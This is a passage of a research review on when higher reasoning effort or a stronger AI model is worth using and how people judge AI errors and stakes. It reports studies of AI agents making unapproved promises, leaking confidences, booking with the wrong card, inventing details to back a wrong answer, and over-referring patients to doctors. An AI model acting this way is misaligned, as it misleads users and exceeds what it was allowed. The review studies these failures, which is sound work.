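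Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested how well models work in teams. Raising the reasoning level from the default to High increased the scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, raising the level from Low to High significantly improved five of ten models, made no clear difference to four, and cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's success rate from 13.5% to 3.0%. Gemini 3.5 Flash used up its 20 steps per round in repetitive loops of reasoning. This kind of harm comes from a limit on steps, so it is unlikely to affect someone asking a chatbot a single question.

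Higher effort helps much more on some tasks. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tests how agents recover when their tools stop working as expected. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of the test's five-task sequences at its lowest effort level and all of them at its highest. In a harder version, its completion rate rose from 10% to 90%.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes a visual test on which longer reasoning helped little. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to the Extra High setting increased its cost per question nearly a hundredfold, but its accuracy rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 was no more accurate when it cost 31 times as much. The models were failing to pick out the relevant details in an image, and reasoning longer rarely fixed that. The questions looked easy to people, who did far better than any of the models, so a user would have had trouble guessing that longer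 reasoning wouldn't help.

Raising effort can also help with one part of a task more than another. In the CoworkerBench tests, it led to 30% fewer failures to do something the task required, but only 10% fewer cases where the agent did something it should have held back from, such as making a promise without approval. A user who wants an agent to finish a report therefore has more reason to raise the effort than one who is worried about what the agent might email to a customer.

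### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. Standard arithmetic benchmarks didn't show the effect, so they built their own tasks. In the simplest, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant statements about probability, and must say how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned longer. When the irrelevant material was Python code, accuracy fell similarly, to about 80%.

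The models' written reasoning shows part of the cause. They tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, and sometimes considered the simple answer before returning to the irrelevant details. They also used complicated solutions when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle. A worried parent's message might also include extra details, such as the child's temperature and the times of earlier doses, but some of those would be relevant and none would be meant to mislead.

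In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it gave less weight to study hours, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing it examples of other students with their grades largely fixed the problem. Ordinary users can do the same when they have a few examples with known answers.

The results varied by model. When Gema and colleagues raised the effort level of OpenAI's o3, it stayed accurate on the fruit question and improved on the version with Python code. They set the reasoning budget themselves, much as a user does with an effort menu, and also compared the shorter and longer of five answers to the same question. These two methods can give different results. On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 did better overall with larger budgets, but its longer answers were less accurate than its shorter ones. Confusion could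 cause both the length and the error, so comparing answers by length doesn't show that a higher effort level would have made the answer worse.

The same problem affects much of the research on *overthinking*. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites five studies in which accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then falls. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports lower accuracy on problems where a model writes more, but also notes that models write more on harder problems. The lower accuracy may therefore be due to the difficulty of the problems rather than the length of the reasoning.

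*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) avoids this by following individual answers. The study interrupted a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, at regular intervals as it worked on 367 mathematics problems and asked for its answer so far. In 253 cases the model reached the right answer and kept it. In 34 it reached the right answer only late, and in 11 it had the right answer but later changed it. Stopping this model early would have lost more correct answers than it saved.

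Other models may lose more accuracy by reasoning too long. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) found that six open models were 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points less accurate at the end of their reasoning than at the best stopping point. But the best stopping point is known only afterwards, and picking the highest of many noisy measurements exaggerates the difference. A user choosing among three to five effort levels couldn't recover all of the lost accuracy.

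It is unclear whether the newest models still fail the fruit question. The 2026 tests above used different tasks, on which more effort rarely caused serious harm.

### Questions of fact

Many everyday questions depend on what a model knows. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models on three sets of factual questions without web search. Reasoning longer did not consistently make most models more accurate. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest reasoning setting, but its accuracy hardly changed.

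False answers often became more common with more reasoning. On the SimpleQA question set, the share of questions that GPT-5 got wrong rose by 9 percentage points between its lowest and highest effort levels. The increase was more than 15 points for GPT-5 mini and 25 for the open model gpt-oss-20b. Errors could rise without accuracy falling because most of the models had been told to say "I don't know" when unsure, and they did so less often with more reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at the lower level. In one case its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", with invented details to support the date, which was wrong.

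Two models, Grok-3 mini and a version of DeepSeek R1, gave fewer false answers with more reasoning, mainly because they declined more questions.

An accuracy score counts a refusal and a false answer as equally bad, but their consequences can be very different. Suppose that raising a model's reasoning effort turns 13 refusals in every 100 questions into attempts, of which 4 are right and 9 are wrong. Even if the extra effort is free, it is worthwhile only if the benefit of a right answer is more than 2.25 times the harm of a wrong one. That may be true in a pub quiz, but it isn't when a parent asks about a child's dose of medicine, because the parent can ask a pharmacist if the model declines to answer.

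Zhao and colleagues also explain why reasoning can't do much for pure recall. A model without search works out its answer from the question and its trained weights, so reasoning can't add a fact that neither contains. If A is an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday, W is the weights and Y is the model's reply, then

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; W),

where I is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. This sets an upper limit, but a quick answer may fall well short of it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

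The two findings are compatible. Zhao and colleagues mostly compared less reasoning with more, and note that some reasoning can still be better than none. Turning reasoning on can help a model recall a fact it has stored, but increasing it further adds little. However, *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes cases in which Qwen3 models answered a trivia question correctly without reasoning and incorrectly with it.

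These results mainly cover models from 2025 working from memory. The limit above doesn't apply to a chatbot that searches the web, because it can bring in new facts. More effort may also lead it to look at more sources. For a question about a current rule or price, turning on search is probably more useful than raising the effort.

A stronger model can make a larger difference because its weights are different. The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's tests fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra. If the rate fell by the same 8 points on a user's own questions, the 61-cent upgrade would be worth its price whenever a false answer cost the user more than about $8.

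### Health, law and money

OpenAI's own results suggest that the choice of model matters less for health questions than many users would expect. Dataconomy reported the company's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default for free users, performed comparably to its best Thinking models on these questions. OpenAI also said that the share of health answers flagged for factual problems in real use had fallen by 71% in two months. If both claims are right, free users gained more from an automatic update than they would have from switching to a reasoning model.

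Models that score "comparably" can still differ in ways that matter. A gap of one percentage point in the rate of harmful errors would be easy to miss in an average score, but it would justify the 61-cent upgrade whenever an error would cost more than $61. The scores also reflect more than errors. OpenAI's tests use realistic health conversations, and doctors write the criteria, which include clear communication and advice to seek care as well as accuracy, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*. A model could therefore lose points for an unclear explanation and still get every dose right. Small differences between published scores also call for caution, since OpenAI had to correct GPT-6 Astra's health results in September 2026 because of a mistake in the test's configuration.

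System cards, the reports that companies publish about a model's abilities and risks, often make it hard to compare effort levels. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 shows how performance changes with effort. For the model's August update, however, OpenAI ran all safety evaluations, including those on mental health, at the lowest level, because that represents most use. It ran the capability tests at the highest level to find the upper limit. Each choice suits its purpose, but comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how more effort would change answers to questions about medication or depression.

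Few studies appear to report error rates by model tier or reasoning effort for everyday legal and financial questions. The nearest evidence comes from CoworkerBench, whose office tasks cover 60 occupations, including auditing. Barres and colleagues graded the technical parts of these tasks separately from the parts that depend on relationships with coworkers. The three weakest combinations of model and effort passed 88.6% of the technical checks, while the three strongest passed 96.1%, reducing errors by 7.5 percentage points. The reduction was larger for keeping confidences, at 16.8 points, but the strongest three still failed 31.4% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the weakest three. Even the strongest combinations were therefore too unreliable to be trusted with confidential information without checking.

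The same tests support Anthropic's advice to lower the effort before switching to a weaker model. Claude Fable 5.2 at Low, its lowest effort level, solved 48.7% of the tasks at $1.05 each. Claude Opus 5.5, a lower-tier model, solved 47.0% at Max for $2.55 each. Raising the effort from Low to Max increased Opus's score from about 20% to 47%, but someone with access to both models could get a similar result for less from Fable at Low.

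### How far the tests resemble ordinary questions

Few of these benchmarks contain questions like the parent's about syrup. Competition problems and graduate science questions have a single correct answer and include all the information needed to find it. People asking about a tenancy dispute or a rash often leave out something important, so a good answer may begin with a question about it. Of these benchmarks, the health conversations are the most similar to such exchanges.

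Benchmark designers also choose tasks that models get wrong, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. Barres and colleagues started with 3,354 generated tasks and kept 100 that at least one of four models had failed at least once. Such tests overstate how often models fail at ordinary work. They probably overstate the benefit of upgrading too, since they leave out the many easy requests that both the weaker and the stronger model get right. So a user can't put a benchmark's error rate into the break-even rule.

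Most benchmarks also count every failure equally. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web agent scores zero whether it declines a task or leaks the user's credit card details, and they found agents that booked flights with the wrong card. An upgrade that removes many harmless failures can therefore rank above one that removes a few disastrous ones.

Rare errors are the hardest to measure. If two models got the dose question wrong 0.2% and 0.1% of the time, as in the invented example, researchers would need to grade about 23,500 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. GPQA Diamond, the largest of Sun and colleagues' four benchmarks, has only 198 questions.

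## Experiments on how well people judge AI error rates

Benchmarks rarely cover a user's own questions, so users have to estimate how often a model gets such questions wrong. They need separate estimates for different kinds of questions. Someone who thinks chatbots are right 90% of the time on every kind of question would expect the same error rate on the dose question as on the logic puzzle, and would have no reason to use a stronger model for one rather than the other.

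Someone who is 90% confident in every answer an AI gives is well calibrated if 90% of the answers are right, but still can't tell which 10% are wrong. Psychologists call the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones *discrimination*. Users need it to choose when to use a stronger model, because the choice is about particular tasks.

### What people infer from one answer

People often judge a model by asking it a few questions and extrapolating from its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this extrapolation the *human generalisation function*. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person gives to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its response to another question, x′.

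One survey asked people recruited online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such responses on 79 tasks from two benchmarks, covering subjects including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. The questions didn't specify a model, so the responses reflect beliefs about language models in general.

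Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, so the team trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would, and showed participants more of those. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time. It predicted that people would revise their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

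Some of the revisions were mistaken. For example, people who saw the model Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it got the sum wrong.

Mistakes like this can make a better model less reliable in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may give it all three kinds of question, and if they ask equal numbers of each, a third of the answers will be wrong. If the user correctly sees that the first model can do only arithmetic, and so gives it only arithmetic, it will make no errors.

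Vafa and colleagues tested eight models for this problem. They scored each prediction as b if the model's answer was right and α(1 − b) if it was wrong, where b is the estimated probability people would give to the model being right and α is the weight placed on errors. A user with these priorities should rely on the model only when b is at least α ÷ (1 + α), which is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99. Participants never saw these weights. The researchers applied them afterwards to BERT's estimates of what people would believe.

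At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models, 0.569. At 99%, it had the lowest, 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the highest, 0.392. The paper argues from these results that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are more serious.

The evidence for that claim is weaker than it sounds, because the gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The scores are also normalised, so at the 99% threshold they mostly reflect how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong, regardless of how many there are. In a hypothetical example, GPT-4 gets 20% of questions wrong and Alpaca 60%, and people are 60% confident that each model will answer those questions correctly. The two models would get nearly the same score, even though people would be wrongly confident about three times as many of Alpaca's answers.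 The results suggest that GPT-4's errors were no easier to foresee than a small model's, but they don't suggest that people would have been better off with the small model.

All eight models are now obsolete, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with newer ones. Current models rarely fail at basic sums, so they probably no longer surprise people in that way. Their remaining errors may be just as hard to predict, since they still fail some visual questions that people find easy.

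### Confidence in an answer already given

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well people judge answers they can see, using 301 participants and three models. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, the probability it assigned internally to its answer, which chatbot users don't normally see.

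For each kind of confidence, the table shows how often a randomly picked right answer had higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model and questions | Model's confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75.1% | 58.9% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 74.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78.1% | 59.2% |

People were also badly calibrated. Steyvers and colleagues grouped the AI's answers by how confident people were in them and compared that confidence with the share that were right. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the two differed by about 29 percentage points on average, mainly because people were overconfident. The models' own confidence was much closer to their accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference between people and models the *calibration gap*. Participants who rated themselves knowledgeable about a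 topic did no better than the rest.

The choice of questions probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The researchers picked questions to spread the models' confidence evenly from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would look overconfident on these questions. The figures in the table are less affected, because they don't depend on how confident people are overall.

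In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People saw either a long explanation (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5), a short one (34 words) or just a statement of how sure the model was. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, which is no real difference. If a higher effort level also produces a longer answer, users may trust it more just because it is longer.

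Changing the wording did help. People lowered their estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure". The researchers then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the responses where the two agreed. With these responses, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, participants did not answer the multiple-choice questions any more accurately, because they usually didn't know enough to correct the model. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Unlike these participants, a chatbot user who learns that an answer is doubtful can ask a stronger model.

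### Waiting and visible reasoning

At higher effort levels, users usually wait longer and often see the model's reasoning. Either could make an answer seem more reliable than it is.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested how waiting for an AI's reply affected 240 people's opinions of it in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*. All of them used GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks, and the software delayed the start of each reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. On average, participants rated the thoughtfulness of the replies 5.76 out of 7 after the 2-second wait and about 6.1 after the longer ones. Their ratings of trust didn't differ significantly. Of the participants who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

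Slower answers had no such advantage in a much larger set of real conversations. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Answers slowed by heavy traffic were no more likely to win the vote. The data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), longer delays even made virtual agents seem less competent.

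The way compar:IA displayed an answer affected visitors' votes far more. The site chose at random whether to show a stored answer all at once or let the answer appear gradually as the model wrote it. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called it incorrect more often when it appeared at once. Chen and colleagues can't say whether people gave credit for visible effort or found the gradual text easier to follow.

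Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026) described a chatbot's displayed thinking time as effort, and said the display made them trust an expert-style bot more. Whether that trust is deserved depends on whether people accept more right answers, more wrong ones, or both. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured acceptance of right and wrong answers separately in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high-school graduates problems that most of them couldn't solve, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. The table shows how often they accepted the AI's answer.

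| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the table, the full reasoning raised acceptance only of correct answers, although the abstract says that reasoning traces made people accept answers regardless of whether they were correct. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of both correct and incorrect answers. Each group had only 25 people, so each figure is based on about 100 judgments, and a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. Only the increases for correct answers, with either the full reasoning or the one-sided argument, reach about that size.

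ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude show summaries of their reasoning rather than the full text, and summaries made no clear difference here. Because these studies kept the answers the same while changing the waiting time or the display, they don't show whether turning on a real reasoning mode raises users' trust by more than it raises accuracy.

### Misjudging what AI adds

Most experiments on judging AI concern whether people should use it at all. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three such studies, with 2,691 participants in total, for *The efficiency-gain illusion*. They preregistered all three, recording their plans before collecting the data. The tasks were simple, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a short thank-you message, and each had an easier and a harder version. The AI was GPT-4o in a chat window beside the task.

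In the first study, people used AI on 47% of tasks, but a separate group, asked what they would prefer, chose it for 33%. On the easier versions of the tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%.

The second study compared predicted with actual savings. One group estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and another did the tasks, with researchers randomly assigning who used AI. The first group expected AI to save an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, which isn't clearly different from zero. On the easier versions, people took 10 seconds longer with AI than alone. People also expected AI to reduce mental effort by 0.90 points on a 7-point scale, but the actual reduction was 0.62.

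Nearly all of the error in people's time estimates came from misjudging how long tasks would take with AI. They predicted their unaided time well (99 seconds, when the actual time was 94) but expected tasks with AI to take 43 seconds when they took 86. Writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds. People choosing between a fast model and a slow one could make the same mistake, because a faster model doesn't shorten the time spent writing the prompt.

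Experience with AI didn't correct these beliefs. In the third study, people who had to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had first worked alone. Those who had used AI were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Their greater use of AI may partly be habit, since they chose minutes later in the same session.

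Using AI for a simple task isn't necessarily a mistake even if it saves no time, because it may prevent errors. Yu and colleagues removed wrong and low-quality answers before comparing times. These made up 4.7% of answers from people working alone and 2.3% of answers from people using AI. Participants also had no personal stake in the results. The study therefore shows that people misjudge speed and effort, but it doesn't show that they misjudge accuracy.

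Other work suggests that people who use AI are poor judges of their own performance. In a study by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence hardly changed. After the explanation, their accuracy was about the same, at 48.8%, but their confidence rose slightly, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

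AI can also hide people's lack of skill until they have to work without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes earlier research in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a chatbot did worse in an exam without it and didn't recognise the decline. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) suggests a likely reason for this, arguing that instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their work. If so, heavy users may get worse at noticing that a task is hard, and providers' advice about effort levels relies on users noticing this.

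### Comparing weaker and stronger models

None of the experiments above had people choose between a weaker and a stronger model. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, a study of labels. They gave each of 162 people one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Each person first read a page describing their model, which for two thirds of them falsely presented it as a higher or lower tier. Participants then used the model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

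The quality of people's work depended on which model they actually used, with no clear effect from how it was described. The description did affect their impressions of the model. Before the tasks, people expecting a better model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those expecting a worse one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. How much a person's impression changed wasn't clearly related to the quality of their work.

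In their analysis, Morabito and colleagues compared people who used equally strong models under different descriptions, and found that the effect of the description wore off. They say that both groups updated "toward reality", but the effect could have worn off even if nobody noticed how good the model was.

People also had little difference between the models to notice on these tasks. Model tier explained only about 7% of the variation in quality, even though the models were up to several generations apart. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores agreed only loosely with those of human raters, who agreed just as loosely with each other. The gap between models may be easier to see on tasks with plainly right or wrong answers, such as calculating a dose, than on tasks such as writing a message or a joke.

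Each participant used only one model, so the study can't show whether people would recognise the better of two. It also didn't ask participants how often the model would fail. No experiment seems to have directly tested yet whether people can tell which tasks need a stronger model. Researchers could do this by asking people to predict how often a weaker and a stronger model would each fail on a range of tasks, then comparing the predicted differences with the real ones.

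### Displays and prompts that might help

Researchers have tried several ways of helping people judge AI answers, and what works seems to depend on the task. In two further experiments, Cohen and colleagues gave each participant ten questions, chosen so that the AI was right on six. One experiment used the visual puzzles again, and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The table shows how often participants answered correctly, both overall and when the AI was wrong.

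| Shown with the AI's answer | Puzzles: right overall | Puzzles: AI errors corrected | LSAT: right overall | LSAT: AI errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written explanation | 53.5–60.5% | 16.2% | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| Probability of each option | 60.5% | 37.5% | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert-written explanation | not tested | not tested | 55.5% | 36.2% |

On the puzzles, people got 24.6% right without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and no display was significantly better than showing the answer alone. Probabilities seemed to help people correct the AI's errors more than explanations did, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Different groups also saw answers from different models, which makes the displays harder to compare.

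On the LSAT questions, AI-written explanations greatly improved people's accuracy. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right and corrected 27.5% of its errors. Those who also saw an explanation got 72.5% right, more than the AI's own 60%. Each group had only 20 people. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one set may be a copying mistake.

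Explanations probably help most when readers can check them. An LSAT question contains everything needed to find the answer, so a careful reader can spot a faulty step. Palod and colleagues used physics and chemistry problems that required knowledge the participants didn't have, and a one-sided explanation didn't make wrong answers easier to reject. The dose question is more like the LSAT. If the chatbot shows 180 ÷ 120 × 5, the parent can check it on a calculator, which may help more than using a stronger model.

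Showing arguments for and against an answer is a promising alternative when readers can't check the reasoning. Palod and colleagues tested five displays, and readers accepted wrong answers least often with this one, at 46.9%. The groups were small, so the improvement needs confirming.

People's preferences aren't a reliable guide to which format to use. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people read reasoning presented in six formats, some of it with a single error inserted. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but found errors more easily in plain step-by-step reasoning. They also mistook correct reasoning for wrong more often in the formats they preferred.

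*Designing Against Deskilling* reports that feedback on people's own thinking led them to hand less work to an AI assistant. That may protect their skills, but it doesn't mean they chose the right tasks to hand over. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier study in which prompts that make people reflect reduced overreliance without making them better at deciding when to rely on AI.

The most useful thing to show users choosing a model would probably be the model's confidence in its answer, since a low figure could prompt them to try a stronger one. The figure would have to be accurate, but Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest, so users who followed the models' stated confidence would upgrade too often on easy questions and too rarely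 on hard ones.

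## Experiments and surveys on how people judge stakes

Even a user who could predict every model's error rate would have to judge how much each error matters. The common rule of saving the stronger model for important tasks relies on people making this judgment and acting on it. A parent may not realise that a dosing mistake could be dangerous, or may know it and still ask whichever model is already open. Surveys and medical studies mostly test whether people recognise the stakes. Experiments that pay for right answers test how people respond to the stakes, because the researchers tell participants exactly what a mistake will cost.

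### What people call high-stakes

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to think of at least two low-stakes and two high-stakes uses of AI. The survey defined high-stakes uses as those where a mistake would "dramatically affect people's lives or wellbeing". For high-stakes uses, 55 people used the word "medical", 22 "life", 18 "treatment" and 17 "car". For low-stakes uses, the most common words were "movie" (28 people), "restaurant" (27) and "dinner" (22).

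Earlier questions in the survey described kidney transplants, self-driving cars in unavoidable crashes and the choice of a restaurant for a birthday dinner, which probably put some of these examples in people's minds. The survey also asked for examples of each kind, so nobody had to notice the stakes unprompted. The results show that people can sort whole subjects into serious and trivial, which is easier than judging a particular request. For example, a restaurant recommendation is high-stakes for someone with a severe nut allergy, while a question about who discovered penicillin is medical but harmless to get wrong.

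People's ratings separate tasks less clearly when each person sees only one. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, asked 143 German students to rate the seriousness of a decision from 0 to 10. The average ratings were 9.4 for reading MRI scans, 8.9 for a driving service, 8.7 for assessing criminal case files, 7.9 for choosing recipes for cooking boxes, 6.3 for a dating service and 5.5 for weather forecasts. The order is sensible, but the students rated recipes nearly as serious as criminal cases, and the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Each student saw only one of the six services, so they had nothing to compare it with. Chatbot users are in a similar position, since they usually think about one request at a time.

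### Judging seriousness within a subject

The best evidence on whether people can tell serious cases from trivial ones within a subject comes from medicine. Researchers describe symptoms to people with no medical training, ask how urgently the patient needs care, and compare the answers with doctors' judgments. Urgency differs from stakes, since the question about syrup, for example, isn't urgent but a mistake could do great harm. Still, someone who mistakes the signs of a brain bleed for an ordinary headache will also underestimate how much a chatbot's answer about it matters.

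In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) collected 45 real descriptions of symptoms from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Two doctors agreed on the right level of care for each: 2 were emergencies, 30 needed a doctor but not urgently, and 13 needed no professional care. The researchers asked 198 Americans to judge 20 cases each. Participants were right 62.4% of the time, and about three quarters of their errors overestimated the care needed, so only about 9% of all judgments were too low. They recognised 79% of the emergencies but just 35% of the cases that needed no professional care. The emergency figure is shaky because it is based on only two cases.

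When choosing a model, overestimating the stakes is usually less harmful than underestimating them. If upgrading costs 61 cents, as in the earlier example, a person who treats a trivial question as serious wastes that amount, while one who treats a serious question as trivial may get a harmful answer where the stronger model would have been right. On these figures, someone who used the stronger model whenever they thought a patient needed a doctor would upgrade for about two thirds of the cases that needed no care, but would rarely miss a serious one.

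A larger British study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), found errors in the opposite direction. It gave 1,298 adults scenarios written by doctors and asked them to choose among five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and tended to underestimate the urgency. Some had an AI model to help, while the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The control group also underestimated the urgency, so being able to look things up wasn't enough to prevent it.

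The choice of cases probably explains part of the disagreement. Nobody can underestimate a case that needs no care or overestimate one that needs an ambulance, so a set with many mild cases leaves more room for overestimates, and one with many severe cases leaves more room for underestimates. Bean and colleagues' ten scenarios included a brain bleed and a blood clot in the lung, as well as a common cold, while only 2 of the 45 Reddit cases were emergencies. The share of overestimates can also differ between sets even when overall accuracy is similar. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* (2021), 91 Americans judged 45 invented cases and got 60.9% right, almost the same as on the Reddit cases, but overestimates made up only 60% of their errors, according to Kopka and colleagues' 2024 comparison. These studies therefore don't show that people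 generally exaggerate or play down medical risks.

They may also make people look more alert than they are in daily life, because the researchers always ask how urgent the case is, and chatbot users usually aren't asked that before they get an answer. The Reddit cases came from people who already thought their symptoms were worth asking about, so they leave out anyone who dismissed a warning sign and never asked.

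Even people who do ask may leave out the details that make a case serious. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations between participants and AI models, and found that 16 began with only part of the information needed. In 7 of the 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Someone who doesn't know which symptoms matter can't tell how serious the question is, and may write a message that makes it look trivial. A stronger model can help by asking better questions, but it can't account for symptoms the user never mentions.

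The American sociologist Rebecca Sandefur has found that people seldom see their civil legal problems, such as disputes over housing or debt, as legal ones. This doesn't mean they underestimate the stakes, since a tenant facing eviction knows that losing a home is serious either way. But a tenant who sees a landlord's letter as part of a personal quarrel may ask a chatbot for a polite reply and not think to ask about deadlines or rights. The request would look like an ordinary writing task to the user and to any software choosing a model.

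### Do AI models judge urgency better than people?

Researchers have given the same 45 Reddit cases to many AI models, so the models' results can be compared directly with people's. Kopka and colleagues tested five chatbots in 2023. Kopka, He and Feufel later tested 22 ChatGPT models, asking each about every case ten times (*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, 2026). The table compares some of the results. Its last row shows the score for giving the same answer to every case.

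| Who judged the cases | Right overall | Right on cases needing no care | Errors that were overestimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 laypeople | 62.4% | 34.6% | 75% |
| Five chatbots, tested in 2023 | 67.6% | 6.2% | 87% |
| o4-mini-high, tested in 2025 | 68.9% | 48% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, tested in 2026 | 51.8% | 1% | Over 99% |
| "See a doctor, but not urgently" every time | 66.7% | 0% | 87% |

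The imaginary judge beats the laypeople and nearly matches the 2023 chatbots because two thirds of the cases need a non-urgent appointment. Overall accuracy on this set is therefore a poor measure of who can tell a serious case from a trivial one. The laypeople recognised more of the cases needing no care than any model except o4-mini and o4-mini-high. o1-mini had the highest overall accuracy, at 74%, but recognised only 15% of the cases that needed no care.

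Newer models were no better on average. GPT-5.2 with reasoning almost never advised anyone to stay at home, and it called close to 30% of the non-urgent cases emergencies. Turning reasoning on raised the share of cases needing no care that GPT-5 recognised from 4% to 26%. The share rose from 5% to 17% for GPT-5.1, but only from 0% to 1% for GPT-5.2. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* reports that models recognised 13% of cases needing no care with a standard prompt and 30% with a prompt modelled on how people recognise familiar situations.

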